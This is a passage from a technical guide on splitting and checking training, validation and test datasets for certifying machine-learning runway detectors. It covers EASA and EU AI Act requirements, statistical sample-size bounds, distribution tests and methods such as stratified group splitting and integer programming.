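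The glossary also equates statistical independence with "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), but independence and identical distribution are separate properties. A training set with extra rainy-night images has a different distribution from the test set, yet it gives no information about particular test images if the two sets come from unrelated flights. Randomly splitting one video produces two sets that have nearly identical distributions and share much of their content. Developers should write separate requirements for the two properties so that a good match in distribution is not mistaken for evidence of independence.

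For low-criticality applications, EASA might accept a test set that shares some data with the other two. This may have only a small effect on the measured miss rate. If 5% of the test images are also in the training set and the detector never misses a runway in those, a true miss rate of 5% would be measured as 4.75%. Near-copies can distort the measurement more because they may affect every test image, and a search for identical files will not find them.

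Cappi and colleagues address near-copies directly. They define two datasets as independent when nobody can predict the data in one by observing the other. No two sets of runway images would meet this definition if it were taken literally, because seeing one set tells a person roughly what to expect from the other. A workable interpretation is that the training images should reveal nothing about particular test images beyond what the general operating conditions already reveal. In recommendation 43, they apply the idea to video, advising developers not to put consecutive images from one video in different sets, because such images are too similar even when they are not identical.

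This recommendation still leaves gaps. A team could put the first nine images of an approach in the training set, discard the next two and put the last nine in the test set. No two consecutive images would be split between the sets, but both sets would show the same runway on the same day in the same light. The wording about consecutive images may allow this, although the broader definition rules it out. The recommendation also covers only the training and test sets. Near-copies between the training and validation sets would lead developers to favour detectors that had memorised the training images, so the invented specification should apply the same rule to all three sets.

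ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar position for road vehicles, but medical regulators go further. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. AuntMinnie's *Global regulators unveil initiative on development of safe AI* lists them, including that datasets should represent the intended patients and that training sets should be independent of test sets. The regulators name patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence between training and test sets. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum kept the independence principle in its 2025 version. For a landing system, the equivalent sources would be the runway, the camera and the airport.

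Some developers and researchers argue for collecting the test data independently instead of dividing one collection, because subsets from the same collection share its faults. EASA's list of possible data errors includes errors from relying on a single source and bias from using different cameras in development and service. If someone recorded the camera's angle wrongly for all 600 approaches in the invented example, the same error would affect all three subsets, and the test would not reveal it. Test data collected by a second team with its own equipment might reveal the error.

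Separate collection is expensive, however, and it does not guarantee different content, because the second team might fly to the same 60 runways. Carefully dividing one collection can keep each runway in only one subset, but a fault in the shared camera would still affect every subset. A demanding specification would require both different runways and a separate collection.

The consequences for the invented dataset are large:

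| Rule for the test set | What the developers can divide | Items with rainy nights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No image also in another subset | 12,000 images | 200 images |
| No approach also in another subset | 600 approaches | 10 approaches |
| No runway also in another subset | 60 runways | 4 runways |
| Separate collection | Nothing, because the test images come from new flights | None until those flights take place |

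A stricter rule makes the test more convincing but the other requirements harder to meet. This may be why guidance leaves the level to developers, although this freedom also lets a team choose a rule that its data already satisfy. To prevent this, the team should choose the rule before it counts how many runways have images of rainy nights.

Some work on compliance does not address independence between the datasets. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, for example, addresses representativeness and completeness under EASA's objectives but assumes that the datasets are independent. That assumption is easier to defend when a simulator generates each encounter afresh. Developers who use real images from a limited number of runways need to show how they divided the images.

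Cappi and colleagues also ask for the images *within* each subset to be independent of one another. Related images reduce the effective sample size, and developers who can't avoid them should use training methods or performance measures that account for the relationships.

### The AI Act and combinations of datasets

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act is more permissive because it lets developers meet its requirements either in individual datasets or in a combination of them. Training, validation and testing datasets for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties.

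The word "combination" has two plausible meanings. It could mean that developers may assemble one training set from several sources, such as an airline's images of dry landings and a test pilot's images of rain. That is compatible with EASA's approach, since the finished training set still has to be complete. It could also mean that the training, validation and test sets only need to be complete together. The developers of the invented system could then put all four rainy-night runways in the training set and argue that the combination covers rainy nights.

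The Act's definitions count against using the second reading for the test set. Article 3 defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before the system reaches the market. A test set with no rainy nights can't confirm how the system performs on them, however many such images are in the training set. The argument is weaker for the validation set, which the Act allows to be a fixed or changing split of the training dataset, though EASA wants three separate and independent datasets.

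Article 10 does not apply directly to a runway detector. Civil aviation is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, a list of products that already have their own safety legislation. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in those products, and Article 10 is not among them. Railways and road vehicles are in the same section, so developers of signal readers and pedestrian detectors are in a similar position.

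The requirements reach aviation through Article 108, which amends the main EU aviation safety regulation. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. EASA's terms of reference for related rulemaking list all related certification specifications among the decisions it intends to amend. A duty to take Article 10 into account does not oblige EASA to copy that article's provision on combinations, so EASA could keep its own requirement for attention to each subset.

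The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. In its proposal, the European Commission cited delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements. Whether Article 10 becomes binding on a runway detector depends on when the EU adopts the corresponding aviation rules and what they require of each subset, not on either of these dates.

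## How large a subset must be and how to check its distribution

EASA does not specify a size for any subset, but developers can calculate how many test images they need from the accuracy they want to claim. EASA's *MLEAP*, a research project that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis completed in 2024, had a target of 95% accuracy for a system that finds damage on aircraft. If that means correct results on 95% of images, testing 59 independent images without an error supports the claim with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 images without an error.

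There is no comparable formula for the training set. EASA asks for bounds on the gap between a model's errors in development and in service. One family of bounds depends on the number of training images and on the VC dimension of the type of model, which is the largest number of examples that such models can fit however the examples are labelled. With the 8,400 training images in the invented example and a VC dimension of only 100, the formula in EASA's guidance gives a bound of 25 percentage points, and neural networks generally have far higher VC dimensions. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose for large networks. It suggests bounds computed from test results instead, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

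The validation set must be large enough to rank detectors. In the earlier comparison, detector A missed about 1.5% of runways overall and detector B missed about 1.6%. If their errors were unrelated, B would score better than A on 1,800 independent images about a third of the time.

### From a claim to a number of images

Recommendation 44 in the Dataset Definition Standard, by Cappi and colleagues, gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

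p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 ln(1/δ) / n

- p is the true error rate, which nobody knows. The standard defines it for classification, but a missed runway can serve as the error.
- p̂ is the error rate measured on the test set.
- n is the number of test images.
- δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. The standard calls δ the "desired confidence level", but the confidence is 1 − δ, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

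The second term on the right allows for the possibility that the measured error rate is lower than the true rate by chance. It grows with the measured rate and shrinks as 1/√n. The third term remains even if the detector makes no errors.

The recommendation requires the test set's size, n, to satisfy this relation, but the relation holds for every n, so it doesn't rule out any size. Developers therefore have to choose a limit for the true error rate themselves and make n large enough to keep the right-hand side below it.

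Suppose the claim is a miss rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and the detector misses nothing in the test. Only the third term, 5.99/n, remains, so the test needs 5,992 images.

The exact binomial bound requires about half as many images. If a detector misses each runway independently with probability p, its chance of missing none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this falls below 5% at 2,995 images. If the detector misses some runways, the bound is the value of p at which that many misses or fewer would have a 5% chance. Recommendation 44 gives a larger figure because it replaces the binomial probabilities with a simpler formula that is always conservative. Its limit is valid, but any statistics package can compute the exact one, which saves thousands of images.

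A test that allows no misses is also hard for a good detector to pass. The last column of this table shows the chance of passing for a detector with a true miss rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the claimed rate.

| Misses allowed | Images needed, recommendation 44 | Images needed, exact bound | Chance of passing the exact test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,992 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,440 | 4,742 | 75% |
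| 2 | 11,454 | 6,294 | 87% |
| 3 | 13,232 | 7,752 | 93% |

The developers must choose a row before the test. If they test 2,995 images and extend the test to 4,742 whenever they find one miss, a detector exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

If a detector misses nothing in a test of n images, 3/n closely approximates the exact upper bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence. A perfect result on the 1,800 invented test images would therefore support a claim that the miss rate is below about 0.17%, if the images were independent. With no misses among the 30 images of rainy nights, the true miss rate on rainy nights could still be as high as 9.5%. Supporting a claim of 1% would take 299 such images, and the whole dataset has only 200. The requirement for 30 images ensures that the test set includes rainy nights, but 30 are too few to show that the detector works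 well in them.

### Performance measures that fit the bounds

These bounds apply to independent trials with two possible outcomes. The per-image miss rate fits if each image shows one runway, because the detector either finds it or misses it. An image may show several pedestrians, however, and the detector may miss them all for the same reason, so these misses may not be independent. Developers can instead count the image as a failure if the detector misses anyone in it. They can likewise count the images with at least one false alarm.

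Mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure in detector research, is not suitable here. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks all predicted boxes in the test set by score and goes down the list, noting the precision at each correct box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. In the simplest version, average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

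Neither bound applies to mAP, because mAP is not a number of failures out of n trials. The effect of an error in one image depends on the scores in all the others. Suppose four images each show one runway, and the detector finds all four. The average precision is 1 if there are no false alarms, or if there is one with a lower score than the four correct boxes. If the false alarm has the highest score, the precision at the four correct boxes is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average falls to 0.68.

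Developers who report mAP can estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw whole runways at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculate mAP, and do this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. If each runway stays in one subset, the invented test set has only nine runways, which is too few for a reliable range. mAP is also more useful for comparing models during development than for supporting a safety claim, because it combines results across score thresholds, while the claim concerns the threshold that the aircraft will use.

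### What correlated images cost

In the invented example, the 1,800 test images come from 90 approaches, with 20 images each. If the detector misses the runway in one image because of glare, it will probably miss it in the next image from that approach. Statisticians measure the loss of precision from such grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per group and r is the correlation between errors on two images in the same group. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

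With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,800 images are equivalent to about 171 independent ones. The upper bound on the miss rate, for a test with no misses, rises from about 0.17% to 1.75%. To support the 0.1% claim with the same kind of data, the developers would need about 31,450 test images from 1,573 approaches, but the whole dataset has only 600 approaches.

Adding approaches increases the test set's effective size far more than taking more images per approach, which barely helps. With 40 images per approach, the test set would have 3,600 images but an effective size of only 176. Even with unlimited images per approach, the effective size could not exceed 180, which is the number of approaches, 90, divided by r.

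Correlation within runways lowers the effective size further. If each of the nine test runways has ten approaches, every image shares its runway with 180 images from other approaches. If errors on images from different approaches to the same runway have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect rises by 18 to 28.5 and the effective size falls to 63. The bound on the miss rate for a test with no misses is then almost 5%.

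The value of r matters a lot but is hard to know. It describes the correlation between a detector's errors, not how similar the images look, so it can differ between detectors tested on the same images. At a miss rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.5 means that if a detector misses the runway in one image, it has about a 50% chance of missing it in any other image from that approach. Developers could estimate r from errors on the validation set, but a good detector makes few errors, and r cannot be estimated from a test with none.

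A safer method, which doesn't need r, is to count an approach as a failure if the detector misses the runway in any of its images. With no failures in 90 independent approaches, the share of approaches with a miss is below 3.3%, and the per-image miss rate can't be higher than that share. If approaches to the same runway are also related, the developers can count runways instead, but no failures at nine runways gives a bound of 28%. An authority that won't accept an assumed value of r should therefore ask for more runways before more images.

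The problem is worse for rainy nights, where two complete approaches provide 40 images, enough to meet the requirement for 30. With r = 0.5, these are equivalent to fewer than four independent images, so a perfect result would be compatible with a miss rate of about 54%.

### Checking one parameter at a time

Engineers check that a test set follows the operational distribution by comparing its images with the proportions in the specification, one parameter at a time. EASA names three statistical tests for parameters such as altitude and time of day. It wants developers to set in advance the requirements for choosing a test, so that they don't pick whichever one their data pass.

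The Z-test, the simplest of the three, compares averages. It would accept a set of images taken only very near the runway and very far from it, as long as the average distance was right.

The chi-squared test compares the number of images in each band of a parameter with the number expected under the prescribed distribution. Engineers divide the parameter into bands, square the difference between the actual and expected numbers in each band, divide the square by the expected number, and add up the results. They then calculate the p-value, which is the chance of a total at least this large if the data followed the prescribed distribution. By convention, the data fail if the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation is reliable only if every band has an expected count of about five or more.

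The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks a parameter such as distance without dividing it into bands. Engineers compare the share of images taken within each distance with the prescribed share and find the largest gap. Suppose 40% of the test images should be from within 1 nautical mile, but 44% are. For 1,800 images the limit is about 0.032, so this gap of 0.04 fails the test. The test may not detect missing images at the ends of the range, because leaving out the farthest 1% creates a gap of only 0.01 there.

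Two other measures describe the size of a mismatch without testing its significance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over the bands, where P is a band's prescribed share and Q its actual share. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when a band that should contain images has almost none. Cramér's V, in the form used for this purpose, is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of images.

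Suppose the specification prescribes 70% of images by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, and the test set has 68%, 22% and 10%. The table compares the results for this test set with those for a set ten times larger with the same shares.

| Measure | 1,800 images | 18,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-squared | 4.6, passes (p-value 0.10) | 46, fails (p-value below 0.000001) |
| KL divergence | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
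| Cramér's V | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The larger set is no less representative, but it fails because a larger sample lets the test detect smaller differences. A small set, by contrast, can pass despite a large mismatch. All images from one approach have nearly the same light, so a fair test of light would count the 90 approaches, not the individual images. Nine approaches should be at night, but a set with only four would still pass. Passing means only that the test found no clear mismatch, which is weak evidence of a match when there are few independent groups. A better requirement would state how large a difference is acceptable, for example that the share of night approaches must be between 8% and 12%.

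### Two aviation trials of these checks

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace that reported in 2023, applied such tests to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. The engineers mainly used the chi-squared test to compare the durations of flight phases with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the tests could reject data that visually matched the target. Changing the significance level could reverse the result, but the engineers would have had to justify the change. Small or empty bands and the limited amount of data also made the tests less reliable.

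In a study published in August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. One parameter, the time until the aircraft would be closest, was almost perfectly uniform, as its target required. The chi-squared test still rejected it at every number of bands they tried. They concluded that the test was useless as a criterion for so much data and replaced it with the KL divergence and Cramér's V. The rows also come in sequences from the same encounters, so the test would probably have been too strict even with less data.

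The two replacements gave conflicting results for relative altitude, the height difference between the aircraft. The KL divergence was 1.0382, which the DLR team rates as "fail", and V was 0.1682, which it rates as "good". The team explains that the divergence is very sensitive to empty bands, and about a tenth of the 100 altitude bands were empty. The team had also assumed a broad normal distribution as the target, based on expert judgement, whereas most of the simulated encounters were within 500 feet.

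However, the published values are inconsistent under the study's own formulas. If both measures used the same bands and target, a V of 0.1682 would limit the divergence to about 0.4. A possible explanation is that V was normalised by the degrees of freedom as well as the number of rows, as the study's discussion describes. With 100 bands, this would make V about ten times smaller than the printed formula does. The printed formula would then give about 1.7, and relative altitude would fail on both measures. The conflicting results are therefore weak evidence that the two measures disagree, and a specification that uses V should include the exact formula.

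The KL divergence is infinite if a required band is empty, so the DLR team gave each empty band a share of one in a million. The result also depends on the size of this substitute share. If ten of 100 equally likely bands are empty and the rest are equally full, the divergence is 0.83, a "fail" on the team's scale. With a substitute share of one in a thousand, it would be 0.15, just inside "good".

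The DLR team warns that its thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The thresholds for V come from conventions in the behavioural sciences, and the team says it must tie them to each parameter's importance for safety before they can support a certification argument. It also proposes a stricter requirement that every band contain at least one row before anyone considers the divergence. Relative altitude does not meet this requirement, so neither of its two ratings would count.

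EASA points out that even a perfect match on the recorded parameters may be too shallow a check for images. It describes a more general method, in which a program estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. Developers can test the program without labelled images by checking that it gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones. They could also measure how similar individual training images are to test images. Engineers on EASA's MLEAP project tried many methods on tables of numbers, images and speech, and found none that was enough by itself. Most of the tools had other purposes, and their results on completeness and representativeness remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis.

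### Combinations of parameters

Checking the shares of night and rain separately can't detect the gap described earlier, in which a test set has the right share of each but no rainy nights. Suppose the specification requires 10% of images to be taken at night and 15% in rain, and set A has the intended mix.

| Condition | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 1,380 | 1,350 |
| Rainy day | 240 | 270 |
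| Dry night | 150 | 180 |
| Rainy night | 30 | 0 |

Both sets have 180 images taken at night and 270 taken in rain, so any test of light alone or weather alone would give the same result for both.

Comparing all four cells at once reveals the difference, but the result depends on the measure. Chi-squared is 40, a clear failure, whereas Cramér's V of 0.15 and the KL divergence of 0.148 both count as "good" under the DLR thresholds. The missing cell should contain only 1.7% of the images, so it has little effect on a measure of the whole distribution. A specification therefore needs a minimum count for each important cell, whatever overall measure it uses.

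Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of parameter values that appear in the data. Pairwise coverage, the target in EASA's Objective LM-16, considers two parameters at a time. In the landing example, each image covers 15 of the 240 pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. But those images would give almost no information about the miss rate in any combination.

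The next table shows how quickly the evidence for each combination shrinks when a specification requires larger combinations. It assumes that the 1,800 test images are independent and spread evenly across the combinations. The last column gives the exact bound for a combination with no misses.

| Parameters combined | Combinations | Images in each | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
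| 2 | 240 | 112 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 28 | 10% |
| 4 | 3,840 | 7 | 35% |
| 6 | 4,096 | Fewer than 1 | No bound for most |

Pairwise coverage is a reasonable general requirement. Developers can add the larger combinations that experts consider dangerous, such as a rainy night close to the runway with a strong crosswind.

Real data can be much less evenly spread. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, published by the DLR researchers in April 2026, examines combinations of three parameters for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It divides relative altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to the closest point into 60, giving 192,000 combinations. The data, again 1.97 million rows, covered 6,455 of them, or 3.4%. When the August study checked the same three parameters separately, 90%,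 64% and 100% of their bands were filled. The altitude range was different, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a difference this large shows how little separate checks reveal about combinations.

The researchers reduced the number of combinations the data had to cover by removing those that could not lead to a collision. With ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close a gap of about 530 feet, so a much larger height difference is not dangerous. They also removed encounters where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. Their program lists the missing combinations so engineers can simulate them.

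Removing impossible combinations is sound practice and would also help with a runway dataset, since a night image can't have the sun in front of the camera. The same study's larger reduction, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, needs more caution because almost all of it came from leaving out the previous advice to the pilot and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. The resulting coverage figure therefore does not apply to encounters with a climbing aircraft. A combination also counts as covered if it contains one row, which shows that the simulation reached it but not that the system gave the right advice there.

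### Reporting operational error from an enriched test set

Developers who enrich the test set to meet minimum counts have to reweight its results, as in the earlier example of detector B. Suppose a cell accounts for 2% of service but 20% of the test images, and the detector misses 10% of the runways in it and 1% elsewhere. The raw miss rate is 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%. Weighted by the operational shares, it is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%.

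The enrichment makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. With 2,000 independent images, the standard error is about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for a test set in operational proportions. The rare cell now has 400 images instead of 40, which reduces its standard error from 4.7 points to 1.5. Developers should therefore report both the reweighted total and the miss rate in each important cell.

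The reweighted rate can't go straight into recommendation 44 or the binomial formula, because both assume every image counts equally. One solution is to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate for each part at 97.5% confidence, then combine the two limits using the operational shares. With 40 misses in the 400 rare images and 16 in the other 1,600, the limits are 13.4% and 1.6%. The combined limit is about 1.9%, with at least 95% confidence.

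This limit doesn't account for errors in the operational shares. If the rare cell turns out to be 4% of service instead of 2%, the estimate rises from 1.18% to 1.36%, so the developers should show the result for a range of plausible shares. Reweighting also can't correct for an empty cell, because there is no miss rate to weight.

The invented dataset doesn't have enough rainy-night images to enrich a test set this much. A fifth of 1,800 is 360, but the dataset has only 200 such images, and the developers also need some of them for training and validation.

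## How to draw subsets that meet the constraints

The invented developers have to divide 200 images of rainy nights among three subsets, and the sizes of the subsets don't determine how. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who want to reuse published AI models, gives 64/16/20 as a conventional split into training, validation and test sets, but notes that there is no consensus on the proportions.

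### How often a random split fails

If the developers shuffle the 12,000 images and take 1,800 for the test set, it will contain an average of 30 images of rainy nights, the required number. The standard deviation is about five images, and about 47% of such splits contain fewer than 30.

Keeping groups whole makes a random split more likely to leave the test set with too few rainy-night images. Suppose only runways A, B, C and D have such images, with 80, 60, 40 and 20 respectively. If each runway independently has a 15% chance of going to the test set, the test set gets none of the four in 52% of splits (0.85⁴). In another 9%, it gets only runway D, which has too few images.

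| What the developers shuffle | Number with rainy nights | Chance of fewer than 30 test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 200 | 47% |
| Approaches | 10 | 54% |
| Runways | 4 | 61% |

Enlarging the test set reduces the risk but takes data from the other subsets. To bring the 61% down to 5%, the developers would have to give each runway a 63% chance of going to the test set. The other subsets can also fail to meet their constraints. With a 70/15/15 split, only 19% of random allocations put at least one of the four runways in each subset.

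### The three-group limit

Some datasets can't be split to meet the constraints by any method. If each group of images must stay whole, it can go into only one subset, so a cell needs images from at least three groups to appear in the training, validation and test sets. Adding a sealed reserve test set raises the minimum to four. Five-part cross-validation with a separate test set requires six groups if every part must contain the cell.

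Three groups are necessary but may not be enough. If three runways had 180, 10 and 10 images of rainy nights, only the first would have the 30 that the test set needs, and assigning it to the test set would leave 10 each for training and validation.

scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold*, part of a widely used open-source library, has a small example at the limit. It divides 17 samples in eight groups into three parts, and the rarer class has six samples, in three of the groups. Each part receives one of those groups, but the class makes up 50%, 33% and 20% of the three parts, compared with 35% of the whole.

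*GRIMM* (2026) applies the limit to protein data, where the groups are clusters of similar sequences. If an enzyme class has three or more clusters, the method divides them roughly 80/10/10 among the three subsets. It handles classes with fewer clusters separately and reserves some single-cluster classes for an additional test on unfamiliar classes. Runway developers could likewise reserve a condition photographed at only one runway for an extra test. This would measure how well the detector performs in a condition missing from its training, but not how well it would perform after training on that condition.

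The limit matters most when developers plan the flights. Ten rainy-night approaches produce as many images at ten runways as at four, but using ten runways gives developers ten groups to allocate instead of four. Developers should therefore set a minimum number of runways, as well as images, for each required cell. Three runways are enough if developers deliberately assign one to each subset. A random 70/15/15 allocation needs 23 runways for a 95% chance that every subset gets at least one.

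### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the developers sort the images by cell, shuffle each cell and divide it in the required proportions. The 200 rainy-night images then always divide into 140, 30 and 30. scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold* stratifies by class label, so every part keeps each class's percentage.

This works well if there are few cells and related images don't have to stay together. With many cells, most contain too few images to divide. In one dataset from Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, 8,000 images had 7,366 different label combinations, so most combinations occurred only once.

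### Iterative stratification

Sechidis and colleagues proposed balancing each label separately instead of each combination. Their method, iterative stratification, works as follows:

1. For each subset, calculate how many images it should have in total and how many with each label.
2. Find the label with the fewest images still to allocate.
3. Give each image with that label to the subset that still needs the most images with it. If subsets tie, choose the one that needs the most images overall, and break any remaining tie at random.
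4. After each image, reduce that subset's remaining needs, both in total and for every label on the image.
5. Return to step 2 until no images remain.

Images with rare labels are assigned to subsets first because a mistake with them is hard to correct later, while common labels still have plenty of images left to restore the balance.

Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random splitting and with stratification by label combination on 13 datasets. Iterative stratification preserved the label proportions best on ten of them, but its subsets were usually further from the intended sizes. In a dataset of nearly 88,000 examples, its subsets differed from the intended size by 71 examples on average, compared with less than one for the other methods. It was also less likely to leave a subset without any examples of a label. For a dataset of 5,000 images with 374 labels,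 split into ten parts, random splitting left 1,140 of the 3,740 label-part pairs without examples, and iterative stratification left 788. No method could have filled every pair, because some labels had only one image.

For the invented dataset, the result depends on how the developers define the labels. If they use "night" and "rain", the method first divides the 1,200 night images into 840, 180 and 180 without considering rain. The number of rainy-night images in the test set therefore still depends on chance, and it falls below 30 nearly half the time. The developers can prevent this by making "rainy night" a separate label.

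Another solution is second-order iterative stratification, which *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (2017) introduced to balance pairs of labels as well as single ones. Some splits of published datasets put as much as 70% of a pair's examples in the test set, according to scikit-multilearn's *Multi-label data stratification*.

*EvoSplit* (2021) uses an evolutionary search, which starts with many candidate splits and repeatedly alters the best of them. *Novel split quality measures for stratified multilabel Cross Validation* (2021) describes a method for very large datasets that should be faster than iterative stratification, but it has three parameters to adjust and produces only two subsets at a time.

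### Splitting whole groups

All these methods allocate images one at a time unless the developers adapt them, so they can put related images in different subsets. Yet Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Image Data Splitting on the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, judged that the most objective way to split the data was by sequences from different places.

The first step is to define the groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends grouping every source record with everything derived from it before splitting. Runway names make this easy, but such records are sometimes missing. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of images of data-centre hardware, instead groups images using a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that changes little when an image changes little. One image becomes the centre of a group, and every ungrouped image whose code differs from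 the centre's in at most six bits joins it. The process then repeats with the next ungrouped image.

*E-Waste-Bench* reports that no test image shares a group with a training image, whereas 75% do in a random split. But this measure misses similar images in different groups. Two images can be close to each other but also close to different centres, and the split may separate them. The method also allows an altered copy to be placed outside its original's group if that group would otherwise exceed 500 images. For runways, a hash is better suited to finding accidental duplicates than to defining the groups, because two approaches to the same runway may look quite different.

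Stratified group splitting then allocates whole groups while keeping the proportions as even as possible across the subsets. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) used such a method to split a leaf detector's images 70/15/15, balancing the object types and keeping near-duplicates together. Balancing may be impossible when there are a few large groups, according to scikit-learn.

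Its function produces parts of roughly equal size, so the invented developers would need an extra step, such as making 20 parts and using 14 for training, three for validation and three for testing. If the four rainy-night runways were in four different parts and the developers chose the test parts at random, the test set would have no rainy nights 49% of the time, so they would need to choose the parts by their contents.

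Keeping groups whole also makes the subsets uneven in size. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) divided motion-sensor data by participant into five parts of 2,812 to 5,413 samples. One model scored 0.62 on the largest part and 0.87 on the smallest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study suggests the uneven division may explain some of the variation.

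### Distance-based methods

Other methods use the distances between images, measured on ODD parameters or on features calculated from the pictures. The Kennard–Stone method, common in chemistry, starts with the two points farthest apart. It then repeatedly adds the point whose nearest selected point is farthest away. Suppose five images are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 and 3.0 nautical miles from the runway, and four are to go to the training set. The method selects 0.1 and 3.0, then 1.5, then 0.6, and leaves 0.5 for testing.

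This gives the training set wide coverage but makes the test too easy, because all the extreme samples are in the training set. A variant in *Improving data splitting for classification applications in spectrochemical analyses* adds random changes to the selection.

SPlit is better suited to choosing a test set because it looks for one that resembles the whole dataset. *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2026) explains that it minimises the energy distance, which has three parts:

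energy distance = 2 × (average distance between a test point and a point in the whole dataset) − (average distance between two test points) − (average distance between two points in the whole dataset)

The first part favours test points close to the rest of the data, and the second favours test points spread far apart. The third part is the same for every split. If a dataset has images taken at 1, 2, 3 and 4 miles, a test set of the images at 1 and 2 miles has an energy distance of 0.75, while a test set of the images at 1 and 3 miles has an energy distance of 0.25.

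*Support points* (2016) defines the ideal positions as the points that minimise this distance. These may not coincide with real images, so *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (2021) takes the nearest real data point to each one. Twinning, a faster algorithm, is based on related theory. *Model predictivity assessment* (2022) notes that a larger set of support points doesn't contain the smaller one, so developers can't extend an existing test set simply by adding points.

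For the invented images, SPlit would make the test set less independent of the training set. The test set that best represents 600 approaches has about three images from each, and most of the other 17 would be in the training set. The developers could avoid this by describing each runway with a few numbers, such as its shares of night and rain images, and choosing nine of the 60 runways by the distances between those descriptions. They would still have to check that each rare cell meets its minimum count.

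### Drawing until a split passes

A simpler method is to draw random allocations of whole runways, check each one against the specification and keep the first that passes. Suppose the training and validation sets each need at least one runway with rainy-night images, and the test set needs 30 such images. About 15% of random allocations meet these requirements, so the developers would need about seven draws on average.

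This method is easy to explain to an auditor. If every allocation is equally likely to be drawn, every passing allocation is equally likely to be chosen. However, the chance of passing falls quickly as requirements accumulate. With ten unrelated cells, each as difficult as rainy nights, about one draw in 190 million would pass. A long series of failures also doesn't prove that no valid split exists.

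### The split as an integer linear programme

The problem can be written exactly as an integer linear programme, in which the unknowns are whole numbers and each requirement is an upper or lower limit on a sum. For each runway g and subset s, x(g, s) is 1 if the runway goes to that subset and 0 if it doesn't. N(g) is the number of images of runway g, and N(g, c) is the number of those images in cell c.

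- **Each runway belongs to one subset:** x(g, training) + x(g, validation) + x(g, test) = 1 for every runway.
- **Each cell meets its minimum:** the sum over all runways of N(g, c) · x(g, s) is at least the number required for cell c in subset s.
- **Each subset has the right size:** the sum of N(g) · x(g, s) is between two limits.
- **Proportions are within range:** to keep night images to at most 12% of the test set, the sum of [N(g, night) − 0.12 · N(g)] · x(g, test) must be no more than zero.

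The last requirement remains linear even though the size of the test set can vary. The developers can also fix some variables in advance, for example by assigning runways from an earlier project to the training set. If several splits pass, they can ask for the one closest to the target proportions.

With 60 runways, the programme has 180 variables and about 4 × 10²⁸ possible allocations. Instead of trying them all, a solver first allows fractions, such as half a runway in the test set, which makes the problem much easier. If this version has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a runway, tries it in each subset in turn and repeats the process, abandoning any branch that can't lead to a valid split or improve on the best one found so far. If it finishes without finding a valid split, this proves that none exists.

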